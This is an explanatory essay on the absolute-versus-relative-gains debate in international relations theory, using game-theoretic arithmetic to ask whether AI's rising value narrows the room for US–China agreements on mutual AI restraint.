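# Relative gains and AI: does a more valuable technology leave rivals less room for mutual restraint?

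## What are absolute and relative gains, and what was the argument about?

In international relations, a state's absolute gain from an agreement is how much better off it is than it would be with no agreement. Its relative gain is its own gain minus its rival's. Scholars have argued since the 1980s about which of these determines how states behave, and when. The question matters for any treaty between rivals, because a deal can make both better off and still leave one further behind the other.

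Suppose a trade agreement would bring state A $10 billion a year and state B $30 billion. Without the agreement, both get nothing. A's absolute gain is $10 billion a year, and its relative gain, which is its gain minus B's, is minus $20 billion. Should A sign?

A neoliberal institutionalist, who stresses how rules and organisations help self-interested states cooperate, would say yes if B can be trusted to keep its side of the deal, because 10 is more than nothing. A realist, who puts power and insecurity at the centre of world politics, would first want to know who B is. If B has claims on A's territory and could spend part of its extra 20 on its army, A may be better off giving up its own 10 to deny B its 30.

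Both schools would advise A to ask for a better split first. A prefers 20 and 20 to 10 and 30 whichever school is right, so hard bargaining over shares isn't evidence that a state cares about relative gains. The schools disagree about what A should do only when 10 and 30 is the last offer.

*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2025), a university teacher's note for students, makes the more radical claim that all gains are relative, because anything states might fight over is divisible and a larger share for one is a smaller share for the other. Its example is the 1993 agreement in which China and India reaffirmed the status quo on their disputed border. India wants more territory than it holds, so by accepting the status quo it did worse than it would have under some other conceivable divisions. This reasoning is right when comparing one division with another. But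 both countries could still be better off than with no agreement, which might mean a damaging standoff, and the older debate was about that comparison.

### Anarchy and the prisoner's dilemma

Both schools started from anarchy, by which they meant that no authority above states could enforce their agreements or protect them. If B breaks the trade agreement, A has no court with a police force to turn to, and if B invades, A has only its own army and any allies that come to its aid.

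Realists drew a gloomy conclusion from this. In *After Hegemony* (1984), Robert Keohane set out to show that it did not follow, even on the realists' own assumptions. He modeled states as rational egoists, which pursue consistent goals and judge outcomes only by their own welfare. He then asked, mainly using the prisoner's dilemma, whether such states could cooperate without a government over them.

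In this game two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or to defect. Keohane used these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Row defects** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The four numbers have standard names. A player who defects against a cooperator gets the temptation T (4), and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff S (1). Two cooperators each get the reward R (3), and two defectors each get the punishment P (2). The game is a prisoner's dilemma because T > R > P > S and R is larger than the average of S and T. The second condition makes steady cooperation better than taking turns at exploiting each other.

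Suppose the two play once. If Column cooperates, Row gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 2 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. Defection is better in both cases, and the same holds for Column, so they end with 2 each when they could have had 3 each. Trust doesn't help, because defecting is strictly better whatever a player believes about the other, as Powell (1994) points out in *Anarchy in international relations theory*.

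But states usually meet more than once. If the same two play round after round, each can threaten to stop cooperating as soon as the other cheats. Whether the threat works depends on how much the players care about later rounds. The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff in the next round is worth today. A government that expects to lose office soon, or doubts that the relationship will last, has a low δ.

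The sum is short. A player who cooperates forever gets 3 now, 3δ from the next round, 3δ² from the one after, and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). A player who cheats gets 4 at once and then, because the other side never cooperates again, 2 in every later round, for a total of 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ). With δ at 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 and cheating 22. With δ at 0.3, cooperation is worth about 4.3 and cheating about 4.9. The two are equal when

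δ = (T − R)/(T − P) = (4 − 3)/(4 − 2) = 0.5.

This is the critical discount factor, the lowest at which the threat of ending cooperation is enough to prevent cheating.

The same arithmetic shows why the neoliberals cared so much about information. If a cheater can hide for n rounds, it collects the temptation payoff n times, and the threat deters it only if δⁿ, rather than δ, is at least 0.5. With yearly rounds and a discount factor of 0.8, a state that could hide its cheating for three years would still do better to comply (0.8³ is about 0.51), but one that could hide it for four years would cheat (0.8⁴ is about 0.41). An inspection scheme that detects cheating sooner can therefore make an agreement hold without changing anybody's motives. Keohane defends international institutions largely because they provide services of this kind.

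Permanent retaliation is the harshest version of the threat. Keohane relied on a milder one, tit for tat, from the political scientist Robert Axelrod. A player using it cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), Axelrod reported computer tournaments in which this simple rule beat cleverer ones. In retrospect, Axelrod (2000) wrote that the "shadow of the future", the weight players give to later rounds, provides the basis for cooperation, even among egoists. Axelrod and Keohane applied the idea to economic and military affairs in "Achieving Cooperation Under Anarchy" (1985), and Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, looked for ways governments could lengthen that shadow.

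The result has limits, and its proponents knew most of them. Repetition makes cooperation possible but not inevitable. If each side expects the other to defect forever, defecting forever is still the best reply. Cooperation also unravels if both sides know which round is the last. Neither can threaten to retaliate after that round, so both defect in it. This makes the threat of retaliation empty in the round before, so both defect there too, and so on back to the start. Keohane thought real governments would not reason in this contorted way. He may be right, but the worry is more serious where one side might eliminate the other. The 2025 *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* observes that such a game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, since the loser does not get to play the next round.

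### The realist reply

Everything so far concerns cheating. The realists' complaint was that a state may have reason to refuse a deal that nobody will break.

Kenneth Waltz had made the point before the neoliberals wrote, in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He argued that insecure states with a chance to cooperate must ask "Who will gain more?" and not only whether both will gain. If the gains divide two to one, the state with the larger share may use it to damage or destroy the other. He added that even if both expected large absolute gains, they would not cooperate so long as each feared what the other would do with its new strength.

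Joseph Grieco, in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988), turned this into a direct attack on Keohane, Axelrod and their allies. He argued that they had misread anarchy. They took it to mean that nobody enforces promises, so the danger was a partner who cheats. Realists think it also means that nobody protects a weak state from a strong one, so a partner who keeps every promise can still be dangerous if it grows stronger than you in the process. On Grieco's account, a state might leave an agreement even when it is fully satisfied with its partner's compliance. Lieshout supposed in *Neo-institutional realism* (1992) that Grieco's article must have become one of the most cited of its time in the field.

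With perfect inspectors, a high discount factor and a credible threat to end the agreement, B would deliver exactly what it promised in the opening deal. The gap of 20 would still open, because it results from B's compliance. Better monitoring may even make A more worried, by showing A how well B is doing.

Grieco could also show that his opponents had left this out by assumption. Keohane's egoists neither gain nor lose because another state gains. Arthur Stein, one of the theorists Grieco criticised, had openly assumed that states look to their own returns, and had called this a liberal view of self-interest. Axelrod's tournaments depended on the same assumption, because he ranked the entries by their total points over all their matches. Tit for tat never defects first, so it can never finish a match ahead of its opponent; it won by helping both players to score well. Axelrod acknowledged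 this and told readers not to be envious. A realist would answer that a state can have reason to worry about another state's gains without being envious, because the other state may use them to buy weapons.

Keohane asked why disadvantaged states join international arrangements that give them fewer benefits than other members. He answered that each state expects to be at least as well off inside as outside, given the constraints it faces. This explains why A might sign an agreement that gives it 10 and B 30, if A cares only about its own gain. It does not explain why A would sign if B's larger gain will later constrain A, and here Grieco seems to have the stronger argument. But Grieco had not shown how often this happens, and he could not have deduced it from the abstract logic of anarchy.

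### What each side conceded

Hardly anyone in the debate took an unconditional position, though textbooks often reduce it to a disagreement between liberals, who think that states pursue absolute gains, and realists, who think that states pursue only relative gains.

On the neoliberal side, Keohane had limited his claim from the start. He expected substantial cooperation among "the advanced market-economy countries", which were largely American allies with little reason to fear each other's armies. He also called rational egoism a simplification that one could later relax. Charles Lipson, another of Grieco's targets, had argued in 1984 that cooperation is harder in security than in economics, because a state that cooperates alone on a military matter may suffer grave losses at once, with no later round to recover them. In *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, a reply to later criticism,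 Keohane and Martin (1995) wrote that their theory shows "under what conditions realist propositions are valid", which concedes that such conditions exist.

The realists also qualified their claims. Waltz's sentence is about states that feel insecure. Grieco held that states care about both kinds of gain, and his formula for the balance included a coefficient for how sensitive a state is to gaps in gains. He expected that sensitivity to be higher toward a long-term adversary than toward an old ally, and higher on security than on prosperity. He also expected it to be higher for states whose power was declining, and on issues where gains convert easily into capabilities or influence. John Mearsheimer, one of the sternest realists, argued in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994) that fear of relative losses and fear of cheating both inhibit cooperation. Even he allowed that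 each state tries to maximise its absolute gains, though he insisted that doing no worse than the other side matters more.

So the disagreement was partly about emphasis. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, described one school as focusing "primarily" on absolute gains and the other "largely" on relative gains. He then proposed to derive the concern for relative gains from the situation states face instead of assuming it. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, argued that this concern obstructs cooperation between two states far more than among many. Something that varies must explain why a state fears its partner's gains in one case and not in another. Anarchy can't explain this because it is always present; France and Germany lived under it in 1914 and still do.

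### From trade to AI

The technology at stake varies. If two states negotiate over shoes, the one that gains more ends up with a richer shoe industry. Artificial intelligence is increasingly useful to both armies and economies, and it may be near the top of Grieco's scale, particularly when the two states are the United States and China.

Mutual AI restraint means that two rivals agree to refrain from some AI development or use, each on condition that the other does too. For example, they could agree that neither country will train a model with more than a set amount of compute (the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models). They could also ban a particular military use, such as letting an AI system decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

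The training cap and the launch ban are both prisoner's dilemmas if each side would most like to be the only one not bound. Both also raise Grieco's worry, the cap probably more than the ban. If the two countries fully honour the cap, the one with more chips gives up large training runs that only it could carry out, while its rival gives up little. The leader may be safer than it would be without a cap and still lose some of its lead. Under the launch ban, each side gives up roughly the same thing and gets roughly the same protection from a catastrophic error.

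If the technology becomes ten times as valuable and everything in the opening deal grows with it, A gains 100 and B gains 300. The agreement is then ten times as attractive to A judged by absolute gains, but A falls behind B by 200 a year instead of 20. Waltz thought that a larger common gain would not help while the fear lasted. Neoliberals would reply that both sides would also lose more by walking away. For AI, the question is whether concern for relative gains rises with the value of the technology, and fast enough to rule out terms of restraint that Washington and Beijing would otherwise both accept.

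## How does concern for relative gains shrink the set of deals two rivals will accept?

Whether a tenfold rise in a technology's value makes A more willing to sign depends on how A weighs its own gain against B's. Grieco and Snidal each used a formula for this. The formulas look different but lead to the same choices, and with some algebra we can use them to work out the effect of the tenfold rise, at least if A's concern about B stays constant.

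### Two formulas for one preference

Grieco proposed his formula in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*. Let V be a state's own gain from an agreement, W its partner's gain, and k the coefficient for its sensitivity to gaps. The state's utility, a number that is higher for outcomes it likes better, is

U = V − k(W − V).

A state loses utility in proportion to the gap in gains if its partner gains more, and the gap adds to its utility if it gains more than its partner. Grieco expected k, the weight a state gives to this gap, to be above zero in every relationship, even between allies.

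In the opening deal, A gets 10 and B gets 30. With k at 0.25, A's utility is 10 − 0.25 × 20 = 5, so A signs. With k at 1, A's utility is 10 − 20 = −10, so A refuses, giving up 10 to keep B from getting 30. A is indifferent when k is 0.5.

Snidal's weight r runs from 0 to 1. A state puts weight r on its relative gain and the remaining 1 − r on its absolute gain:

(1 − r)V + r(V − W) = V − rW.

The weight r is how much a state counts a rival's gain against its own. At r = 0 the state ignores the rival's gain, and at r = 1 each dollar the rival gains cancels a dollar of the state's own gain.

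To get from one formula to the other, collect the terms in Grieco's to obtain (1 + k)V − kW, and then divide by 1 + k. Dividing by a positive number changes the units of utility but not which deals a state prefers, and the result is V − rW with

r = k/(1 + k).

A k of 1 therefore corresponds to an r of 0.5, a k of 4 to 0.8, and a k of 9 to 0.9. However large k becomes, r stays below 1, so a state that follows Grieco's formula always cares somewhat about its own gain. This is easy to miss in his prose, where he wrote that a state will decline to cooperate if it believes its partners are achieving relatively greater gains.

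Lieshout noticed the mismatch between Grieco's prose and his formula and thought it a serious defect. In his example, a state expects 25 units from an agreement and its partner expects 60. By the rule in Grieco's prose, the state refuses because its partner gains 35 more. By the formula, with k at 0.7, the state's utility is 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so it agrees. Lieshout complained that Grieco had introduced k to show why cooperation is hard, yet for values of k up to 1 it could make cooperation easier. That is true, but it seems a better argument against the prose than against the formula. Grieco said that states care about both absolute and relative gains, and a state that refused every deal in which its partner got slightly more would care only about relative gains.

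Lieshout's objection about the status quo is more serious. He argued that Grieco ignored what happens to a state without the agreement. Measuring V and W from the no-agreement outcome fixes part of this. But suppose a state faces certain destruction by an enemy, and an alliance would save it while bringing its ally three times as much. With r at 0.5, the state's utility from the alliance is 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5, so the formula implies that it should refuse and perish. Lieshout thought a real state would join. A state fears a partner's gains because of what the partner might do to it later, and that fear is no reason to choose certain destruction now. So r can't be a fixed trait that a state has in every negotiation. The calculations here take r as given and don't explain where it comes from.

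### How even the split must be

A state accepts a deal if V − rW is at least zero. When both states gain, this means that V/W must be at least r. A state with an r of 0.5 must get at least half of what its rival gets, so Waltz's two-to-one division is the least favorable split it will accept. The opening deal gives A a third of what B gets, so A signs only if its r is no higher than a third.

Now let the two states divide a joint gain, with a share s for A and 1 − s for B. A accepts if

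s − r(1 − s) ≥ 0, or s ≥ r/(1 + r).

B needs the same minimum if it has the same r, so A's share can't exceed 1/(1 + r). Between these limits lies the zone of acceptable terms, the set of possible agreements that both rivals prefer to no agreement. (At the limits themselves one side is indifferent.) Its width is

1/(1 + r) − r/(1 + r) = (1 − r)/(1 + r).

The values of r in the table are illustrations, not estimates for any government.

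| Weight r | Grieco's k | Smallest share each side accepts | Acceptable shares for A | Width of the zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 33% | 33% to 67% | 33% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 44% | 44% to 56% | 11% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 47% | 47% to 53% | 5% |

Concern for relative gains removes deals from this zone and never adds any. With r at 0.5, A might like an agreement that left it 10 worse off and B 30 worse off, since A's utility would be −10 + 15 = 5, but B would refuse. If both accept a deal, then V ≥ rW and W ≥ rV, so V ≥ r²V. If r is below 1, V therefore cannot be negative. The same goes for W, so two egoists would also sign the deal.

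An even split stays in the zone for every r below 1. If the two sides can divide the gain as they like, for instance by adding a cash payment, even intense concern for relative gains rules out only unequal agreements. The concern is a more serious obstacle when the shares are harder to even out. If the only deal on offer splits the gain 60 to 40 and the side with less can't be compensated, rivals with r at 0.5 will accept it, but rivals with r at 0.8 will not.

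A narrow zone also leaves little room for error in judging who gains what. Suppose r is 0.9 and the negotiators aim for an even split. A's minimum is 47.4%, which is 2.6 percentage points below an even share. If A's analysts underestimate its share by 3 points, A rejects an even deal. If r were 0.5, they would have to underestimate it by about 17 points for A to reject the deal. Some joint gains, such as a lower risk of war, are so hard to measure that an error of 3 points would be very small.

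Concern for relative gains also makes haggling worse. When A wins one more point of a joint gain of 100, it gains 1 and B loses 1, so A's utility rises by 1 + r. A higher r also makes the agreement worth less to A. At r = 0, an even split is worth 50 to A and an extra point adds 1, or 2% of the deal's value. At r = 0.9, an even split is worth only 50 − 45 = 5, and an extra point adds 1.9, or 38%. Two rivals who both prefer the agreement to none may therefore still spend years arguing over a point or two.

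The rivals can have different values of r. If A's is 0.9 and B's is 0, A still insists on at least 47% but B will accept anything, so the zone is 53% wide. Nearly all of the deals that drop out would have favoured B. A state that is concerned about relative gains can therefore get a better deal, provided that its rival is unconcerned and believes that the state's concern is real. This gives a government a reason to exaggerate its concern. If both sides really have an r of 0.9, the zone is a tenth as wide.

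### How patient the rivals must be

Even after both sides accept terms, each may be tempted to cheat. In one prisoner's dilemma, a lone cheater gets 200, two cooperators get 100 each, two defectors get 0, and a lone cooperator gets −100. These payoffs come from subtracting 2 from each payoff in Keohane's game and multiplying the results by 100, which leaves the critical discount factor for egoists at 0.5.

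If each side counts the other's payoff with weight r, the payoffs become:

- 200 + 100r for cheating alone, because the victim's loss of 100 now counts in the cheater's favour
- 100 − 100r for mutual cooperation, because the partner's 100 counts against one's own
- 0 for mutual defection, as before
- −100 − 200r for cooperating alone

Putting these into (T − R)/(T − P), the formula for the critical discount factor, gives

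(100 + 200r)/(200 + 100r) = (1 + 2r)/(2 + r).

The last column of the next table applies this to hidden cheating. It shows the maximum number of years a state could expect to hide its cheating and still do better by complying, assuming yearly rounds and a discount factor of 0.95. These figures are also illustrative and depend on the payoffs.

| Weight r | Value of mutual cooperation | Value of cheating alone | Critical discount factor | Years of hidden cheating the threat can deter |
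|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 200 | 0.50 | 13 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 250 | 0.80 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 280 | 0.93 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 290 | 0.97 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 300 | 1 | 0 |

The threat of ending cooperation deters both sides from cheating. As r rises, each side has less to lose if cooperation ends, because its rival's loss offsets part of its own. Each also has more to gain from cheating, because cheating hurts the rival. A government must then care a great deal about distant rounds for the small, repeated benefits of cooperation to outweigh the one large gain from cheating. At r = 1, the two utilities add up to zero in every outcome. The cheater then loses nothing when cooperation ends, so the threat fails however much governments value future rounds.

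The formula leaves out the payoff for cooperating alone because it assumes that each side expects the other to comply at first. A real government may doubt this. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and A thinks that B will either comply for as long as A does or cheat from the start. With r at 0, A should cooperate if it thinks there is at least an 11% chance that B will comply. With r at 0.5, the chance has to be at least 44%, partly because A, if it complies alone, now minds B's gain of 200 as well as its own loss of 100.

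Uneven terms make enforcement harder still. Suppose the payoffs for cheating stay the same, r is 0.5, and mutual cooperation brings A 80 and B 120. A's share is 40%, which is within the 33% to 67% range that both would sign. But A's utility from cooperating is only 80 − 60 = 20, and its critical discount factor is 0.92, against 0.68 for B. If both have a discount factor of 0.9, A would sign this agreement and then break it. Only shares between about 42% and 58% would hold. With r at 0.8, both would sign any split that gives each side between 44% and 56%, but none would hold.

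In this example, the need for patience rules out agreements before the need for fairness does. A smaller temptation to cheat or quicker detection would leave more room for agreement. But a patient government, one that cares a lot about the distant future, also has more reason to hold out for better terms, since it expects to live with them for a long time.

In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Snidal found that concern for relative gains matters much less if the situation was not a prisoner's dilemma to begin with. Consider a stag hunt, in which each side likes mutual cooperation best but fears being the only one to cooperate. Suppose mutual cooperation pays each side 200, defecting alone pays 100, mutual defection pays 0, and cooperating alone pays −100. Two players who care only about their own payoffs and trust each other need no threats, because defecting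 against a cooperator pays 100 instead of 200.

With the weight r added, mutual cooperation is worth 200 − 200r and cheating is worth 100 + 100r, so cheating is better only when r exceeds a third. Above that level the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma, which fits Snidal's remark that relative gains provide an important justification for treating anarchy as a prisoner's dilemma. But this dilemma is milder than the earlier game. At r = 0.5 the critical discount factor is 0.33, compared with 0.80 in the earlier game. At r = 0.9 the difference nearly disappears, with 0.89 here and 0.97 in the earlier game.

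### What larger stakes change

If the technology becomes ten times as valuable, the opening deal brings A 100 and B 300. With r at 0.5, A's utility falls from 10 − 15 = −5 to 100 − 150 = −50, and A refuses the deal in both cases. With r at 0.25, A's utility rises from 2.5 to 25, and A accepts in both cases. Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number m turns V − rW into m(V − rW), which has the same sign. A's decision depends on the ratio V/W, which does not change.

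The critical discount factor also stays the same. With r at 0.5 and payoffs ten times as large, cheating is worth 2,500 and mutual cooperation 500, and (2,500 − 500)/2,500 is 0.8, as before. Higher stakes increase both the gap, as realists argue, and the benefit, as neoliberals argue, and for a fixed r the two effects cancel exactly. Measured in dollars, the zone of acceptable deals becomes ten times as wide, and a fixed cost, such as the price of an inspection agency, is a smaller share of the joint gain.

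Larger stakes therefore shrink the zone of acceptable terms only if they raise r or change some payoffs more than others. Raising r from 0.5 to 0.8 would narrow the zone from 33% to 11% of the joint gain, however large that gain is.

Uneven growth in payoffs can also make cooperation harder to enforce. Suppose a new technology makes cheating more destructive, so that a lone cooperator loses 300 instead of 100, and nothing else changes. Egoists still need a discount factor of 0.5, because they don't care how much the victim loses. Two rivals with r at 0.5 now need 0.86 instead of 0.80. If the cheater's own prize also doubles, from 200 to 400, egoists need 0.75 and the rivals 0.91. Losses to both sides when neither holds back make cooperation easier to enforce, because its collapse then hurts both sides more.

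To show that AI leaves rivals less room for agreement, one must show that a rival's gains have become more threatening, or that the payoff from breaking an agreement has grown faster than the payoff from keeping it. AI's growing value to armies and economies is not enough evidence by itself.

### More than two states

All of this assumes that there are only two states. Snidal found that the effect of relative gains weakens as the number of states increases. This happens, for example, if each state compares itself with the average of all the others. In a world of n states, a state with total weight r then puts only r/(n − 1) on any one partner. If two states make a deal and the rest gain nothing from it, this smaller weight replaces r in the earlier formulas. The table uses a total weight of 0.9, again as an illustration.

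| States in the world (n) | Weight on the partner | Smallest share each side accepts | Width of the zone | Critical discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 47% | 5% | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 31% | 38% | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.225 | 18% | 63% | 0.65 |

Adding a third state can give states that care only about relative position a reason to make a deal. Suppose there are three such states, so that r is 1. If A and B make a deal that brings each of them 50, A stays level with B and pulls ahead of C, and its utility is 50 − 0.5 × 50 = 25. If A refuses and B makes the deal with C instead, A falls behind both of them and its utility is −50. With only two states, A's utility would be 0 whether it accepted or refused.

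The benefit depends on some states being left out of the gains. If every state gains the same amount V, the average gain of the others is also V, and each state's utility is (1 − r)V however many states there are. A researcher made a similar objection in a project summary on CORDIS, the European Union's database of the research it funds. The researcher argued that Snidal's model covered only two cooperating states and that its conclusions were wrong for public goods, which nobody can be kept from enjoying, when many states provide them. The researcher bases this on a master's dissertation and gives no proof in the summary, but the case of equal gains supports at least part of it.

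In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco criticized Snidal's model more broadly, arguing that Snidal had chosen assumptions that let him avoid the realist arguments instead of confronting them. Snidal defended the model and added a proof meant to show that relative gains have less effect as the number of states grows, even without the assumptions Grieco disliked.

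A proof of that kind can settle whether the result is sound, but not how many states count. The r/(n − 1) illustration spreads a state's concern evenly over all the others, whereas a government that sees one country as its main rival concentrates its concern there. Suppose there are five states, A's total weight is 0.9, and A directs 80% of its concern at B. The weight on B is then 0.72, compared with 0.225 under an even split. If B puts the same weight on A, the zone between them is 16% wide instead of 63%, and the critical discount factor is 0.90 instead of 0.65.

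Snidal allowed that concern for relative gains could still shape who cooperates with whom if only a few states dominate world politics. If the United States and China are far ahead of everyone else in AI and worry mostly about each other, the two-state figures are the better guide to a deal between them. Other countries might even make such a deal harder if they could catch up while the two leaders paused.

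## Under what conditions does a rival's larger gain become a threat?

Robert Powell argued that a rival's larger gain is dangerous when the rival could use it to win a fight worth starting. The states in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* care only about their own payoffs (r = 0), but a gain today can improve a state's chance of winning by force later. A state that is indifferent to its rival's welfare may therefore turn down a profitable deal because of what the rival would do with its share.

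Economists explain the behaviour of firms in a similar way. They assume that a firm maximises profit whether it has a thousand competitors or none, and they explain its prices by the market it is in. The teaching note *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* points out that the two schools of international relations had instead given states different preferences, so they were arguing about assumptions that evidence about behaviour could not settle. Powell left the preferences alone and changed the constraints, above all how much states lose by fighting. In his model, cooperation fails when they lose little, but states behave as if only absolute gains mattered when they lose a lot. Many of the differences between the schools are then special cases of one model.

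### One deal and two costs of fighting

A simplified version with invented numbers has two stages. In the first, A decides whether to accept the opening deal, which brings A 10 and B 30. In the second, the two countries share a prize worth 100, such as a disputed sea with oil under it. B can leave the sea evenly divided, at 50 each, or fight for all of it, in which case each side loses c in the fighting. Without the deal, each side would have a 50% chance of winning. Every unit by which B's gain exceeds A's adds one percentage point to B's chance, so the deal raises it to 70%.

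Suppose c, the amount each side loses by fighting, is 10. If A signs the deal, B expects 70 − 10 = 60 from fighting and 50 from peace, so B fights. A then expects 30 − 10 = 20 from the war plus 10 from the deal, for a total of 30. If A refuses the deal, B has no reason to fight and A gets 50, so A should refuse.

If c is 30, B expects only 70 − 30 = 40 from fighting and keeps the peace. A ends up with 60, so it should sign. Someone who saw only these two decisions might conclude that A cared intensely about relative gains in one case and not at all in the other, although A's preferences were the same in both.

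When fighting does little damage, both sides would be better off if B could bind itself not to use its advantage. A would get 60 and B 80, instead of 50 each. B would promise this in advance, but once A has signed, B can gain 10 by breaking the promise. Inspectors who check that both sides honour the original deal can't prevent that. Giving B a larger share of the prize later wouldn't help A either. B would want at least 60 of the prize to stay at peace, so A would have to hand over at least 10, which is all it had gained from the deal.

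A more even split removes B's incentive to fight. If A got 16 and B got 24, B would have a 58% chance of winning, and fighting would bring it 48, less than it already has.

### The tolerable gap

In general, let x be B's lead and let a be its convertibility, which is how readily a lead can be turned into coercive power. A lead of x raises B's chance of prevailing in a confrontation from 1/2 to 1/2 + ax. The prize is V (a letter that stood for a state's own gain in the earlier formulas) and the cost of a confrontation is c. B gets V/2 from peace and (1/2 + ax)V − c from coercion, so coercion pays when

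axV > c.

The largest lead that A can safely let B have is therefore

x = c/(aV).

The values in the table are again only illustrations.

| Convertibility a | Prize V | Cost c | Tolerable gap | B's chance of winning at that gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 0.2 | 70% |
| 1 | 200 | 20 | 0.1 | 60% |
| 1 | 200 | 40 | 0.2 | 70% |
| 2 | 100 | 20 | 0.1 | 70% |
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 0.5 | 100% |

Doubling the prize halves the gap that A can tolerate, so rising stakes leave rivals less room for restraint if a confrontation would be no more destructive than before. If it would be twice as destructive, the tolerable gap returns to 0.2. A technology that makes victory more valuable could also make war more destructive, and it narrows the tolerable gap only if the value of victory grows faster than the destruction.

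In the last row, the cost is half the prize, so even a certain victory is no longer worth fighting for and A can ignore B's lead. Nuclear weapons that can survive a first strike have roughly this effect, unless B's lead includes a way to destroy them.

With a fixed r, multiplying every payoff by the same number changed nobody's decision, but here it can. Suppose the prize doubles to 200 and the deal doubles to 20 for A and 60 for B. B's lead is now 0.4, so coercion would bring it 0.4 × 200 = 80 more than its even share, before costs, compared with 20 in the original deal. The cost of fighting would have to quadruple to keep the peace. If military power also becomes twice as expensive, however, a gap of 40 gives B only the advantage that a gap of 20 gave it before, and the cost of fighting only has to double.

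The formula also assumes that the two sides start with equal shares. If B already held 70% of the prize, a 70% chance of winning would give it no reason to fight. War becomes attractive when a state could win much more by force than it already has. A rising state may therefore stay peaceful if its share keeps pace with its strength. For A, this would lower the risk of war but also mean a smaller share.

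B's lead may be too small to matter. In *Trading with the Enemy*, Liberman (1996) expected this to be true of trade because the countries that threaten each other most are likely to make only small relative gains from it.

### Gains that accumulate

A lead that is harmless this year may become a threat later. John Matthews argued in *Current Gains and Future Outcomes* (1996) that relative gains matter most when they are cumulative, meaning an advantage in one round helps a state do better in the next.

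Whether B's larger gain becomes a threat to A depends partly on what happens to the lead B already has. Suppose an agreement adds 0.03 to B's lead every year, and A can tolerate a lead of 0.2. If nothing else changes the lead, it passes 0.2 in the seventh year. If the existing lead also grows by 20% a year, perhaps because B reinvests its profits in research, it passes 0.2 in the fifth. But if A can copy enough of what B has learned to erase half of the existing lead each year, the lead levels off at 0.06, which A can tolerate.

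A lead becomes dangerous sooner when the prize is larger. If V doubles and nothing else changes, the tolerable gap is 0.1. A lead that adds up becomes dangerous in the fourth year and one that compounds in the third, while the lead that A keeps eroding is still safe. How fast a rival can catch up may therefore matter more than how unequal the terms are in the first year.

James Fearon studied a related problem in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*. Two states bargain over territory repeatedly, and each division determines their odds of winning a war in the next period. Those odds also set the disagreement point, which is what each side could expect if talks broke down. A state that gives up a mountain pass can therefore expect less if the next round of talks fails. The stronger state can profit from its lead without fighting, because its rival knows roughly how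 a war would go.

A has a reason to object early because B's gains accumulate. In the seven-year case, B's lead in the first year is only 0.03, but a government that waits until the lead is visibly dangerous may no longer be able to remove it by leaving the agreement. This reasoning can also be abused, because almost any gain passes any threshold if extrapolated far enough. A claim that a lead will become decisive therefore needs some evidence that the lead will last.

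### Offence and defence

How much force a state can buy with its lead, and at what cost, depends partly on military technology. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Robert Jervis argued that a state that arms only to protect itself can make its neighbours less safe, so that they arm too and everyone ends up poorer and no more secure. He thought this dilemma was worse when attacking is easier than defending, and when the weapons and policies that protect a state look the same as those that threaten its neighbours.

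An advantage for the defence widens the tolerable gap, because it raises c for the attacker and lowers a. A had to refuse the opening deal when c was 10 and a was 1. If c stays at 10 but the terrain and weapons favour the defender so strongly that a falls to 0.25, B's lead of 0.2 raises its chance of winning only to 55%. Fighting would then bring B 45, so B stays at peace and A can sign.

Jervis's other variable concerns what the gain consists of. B's extra 20 threatens A if B spends it on tanks, but A has little to fear if B spends it on fortifications that can't move. When defensive weapons are easy to tell from offensive ones, states can agree to limit the offensive ones, and a state that wants only safety can buy defensive ones without alarming others. Many technologies serve both purposes, and with those A has to worry about the whole gap.

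Governments also act on what they believe about a and c, which may be wrong. Before 1914, European general staffs expected attackers to win quickly. Years of trench warfare proved them badly wrong, but by then they had already acted on their fear of falling behind.

*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) argues that a shift toward offence does not always leave states worse off. In its model, two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a strong advantage, because attacking is hard and a small, cheap arsenal is enough to deter it. As the advantage shifts toward offence, their welfare falls and then partly recovers, so a strong offensive advantage is worse for them than a strong defensive one but better than a balance in between.

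This result is compatible with the tolerable gap because the gap and welfare measure different things. Easier attack shrinks the lead that A can tolerate, but welfare also includes what the states spend on weapons, and that spending need not rise or fall with the danger from a given lead. A shift toward the offence is therefore not a reliable measure of how much two states have lost.

### Intentions

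In the two-stage example, B fights whenever fighting would leave it better off, but many governments wouldn't. If A thinks there is a probability q that B would, then with c at 10, signing the deal brings A a certain gain of 10 and a loss of 30 with probability q, so A should sign if q is below a third. If the prize doubles to 200, the loss from a war rises to 50, so A needs to trust B more and should sign only if q is below a fifth.

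Offensive realists such as Mearsheimer think that states can almost never trust each other's intentions and must assume the worst. Charles Glaser and others reply that an uncertain state often takes less risk by trying to cooperate than by adopting a hostile policy, which could make an enemy of a country that meant no harm. A well-meaning state can also send costly signals, which are actions that would require too great a sacrifice from a hostile state. For example, it can cut its forces, pass up an easy conquest or invest mainly in defence.

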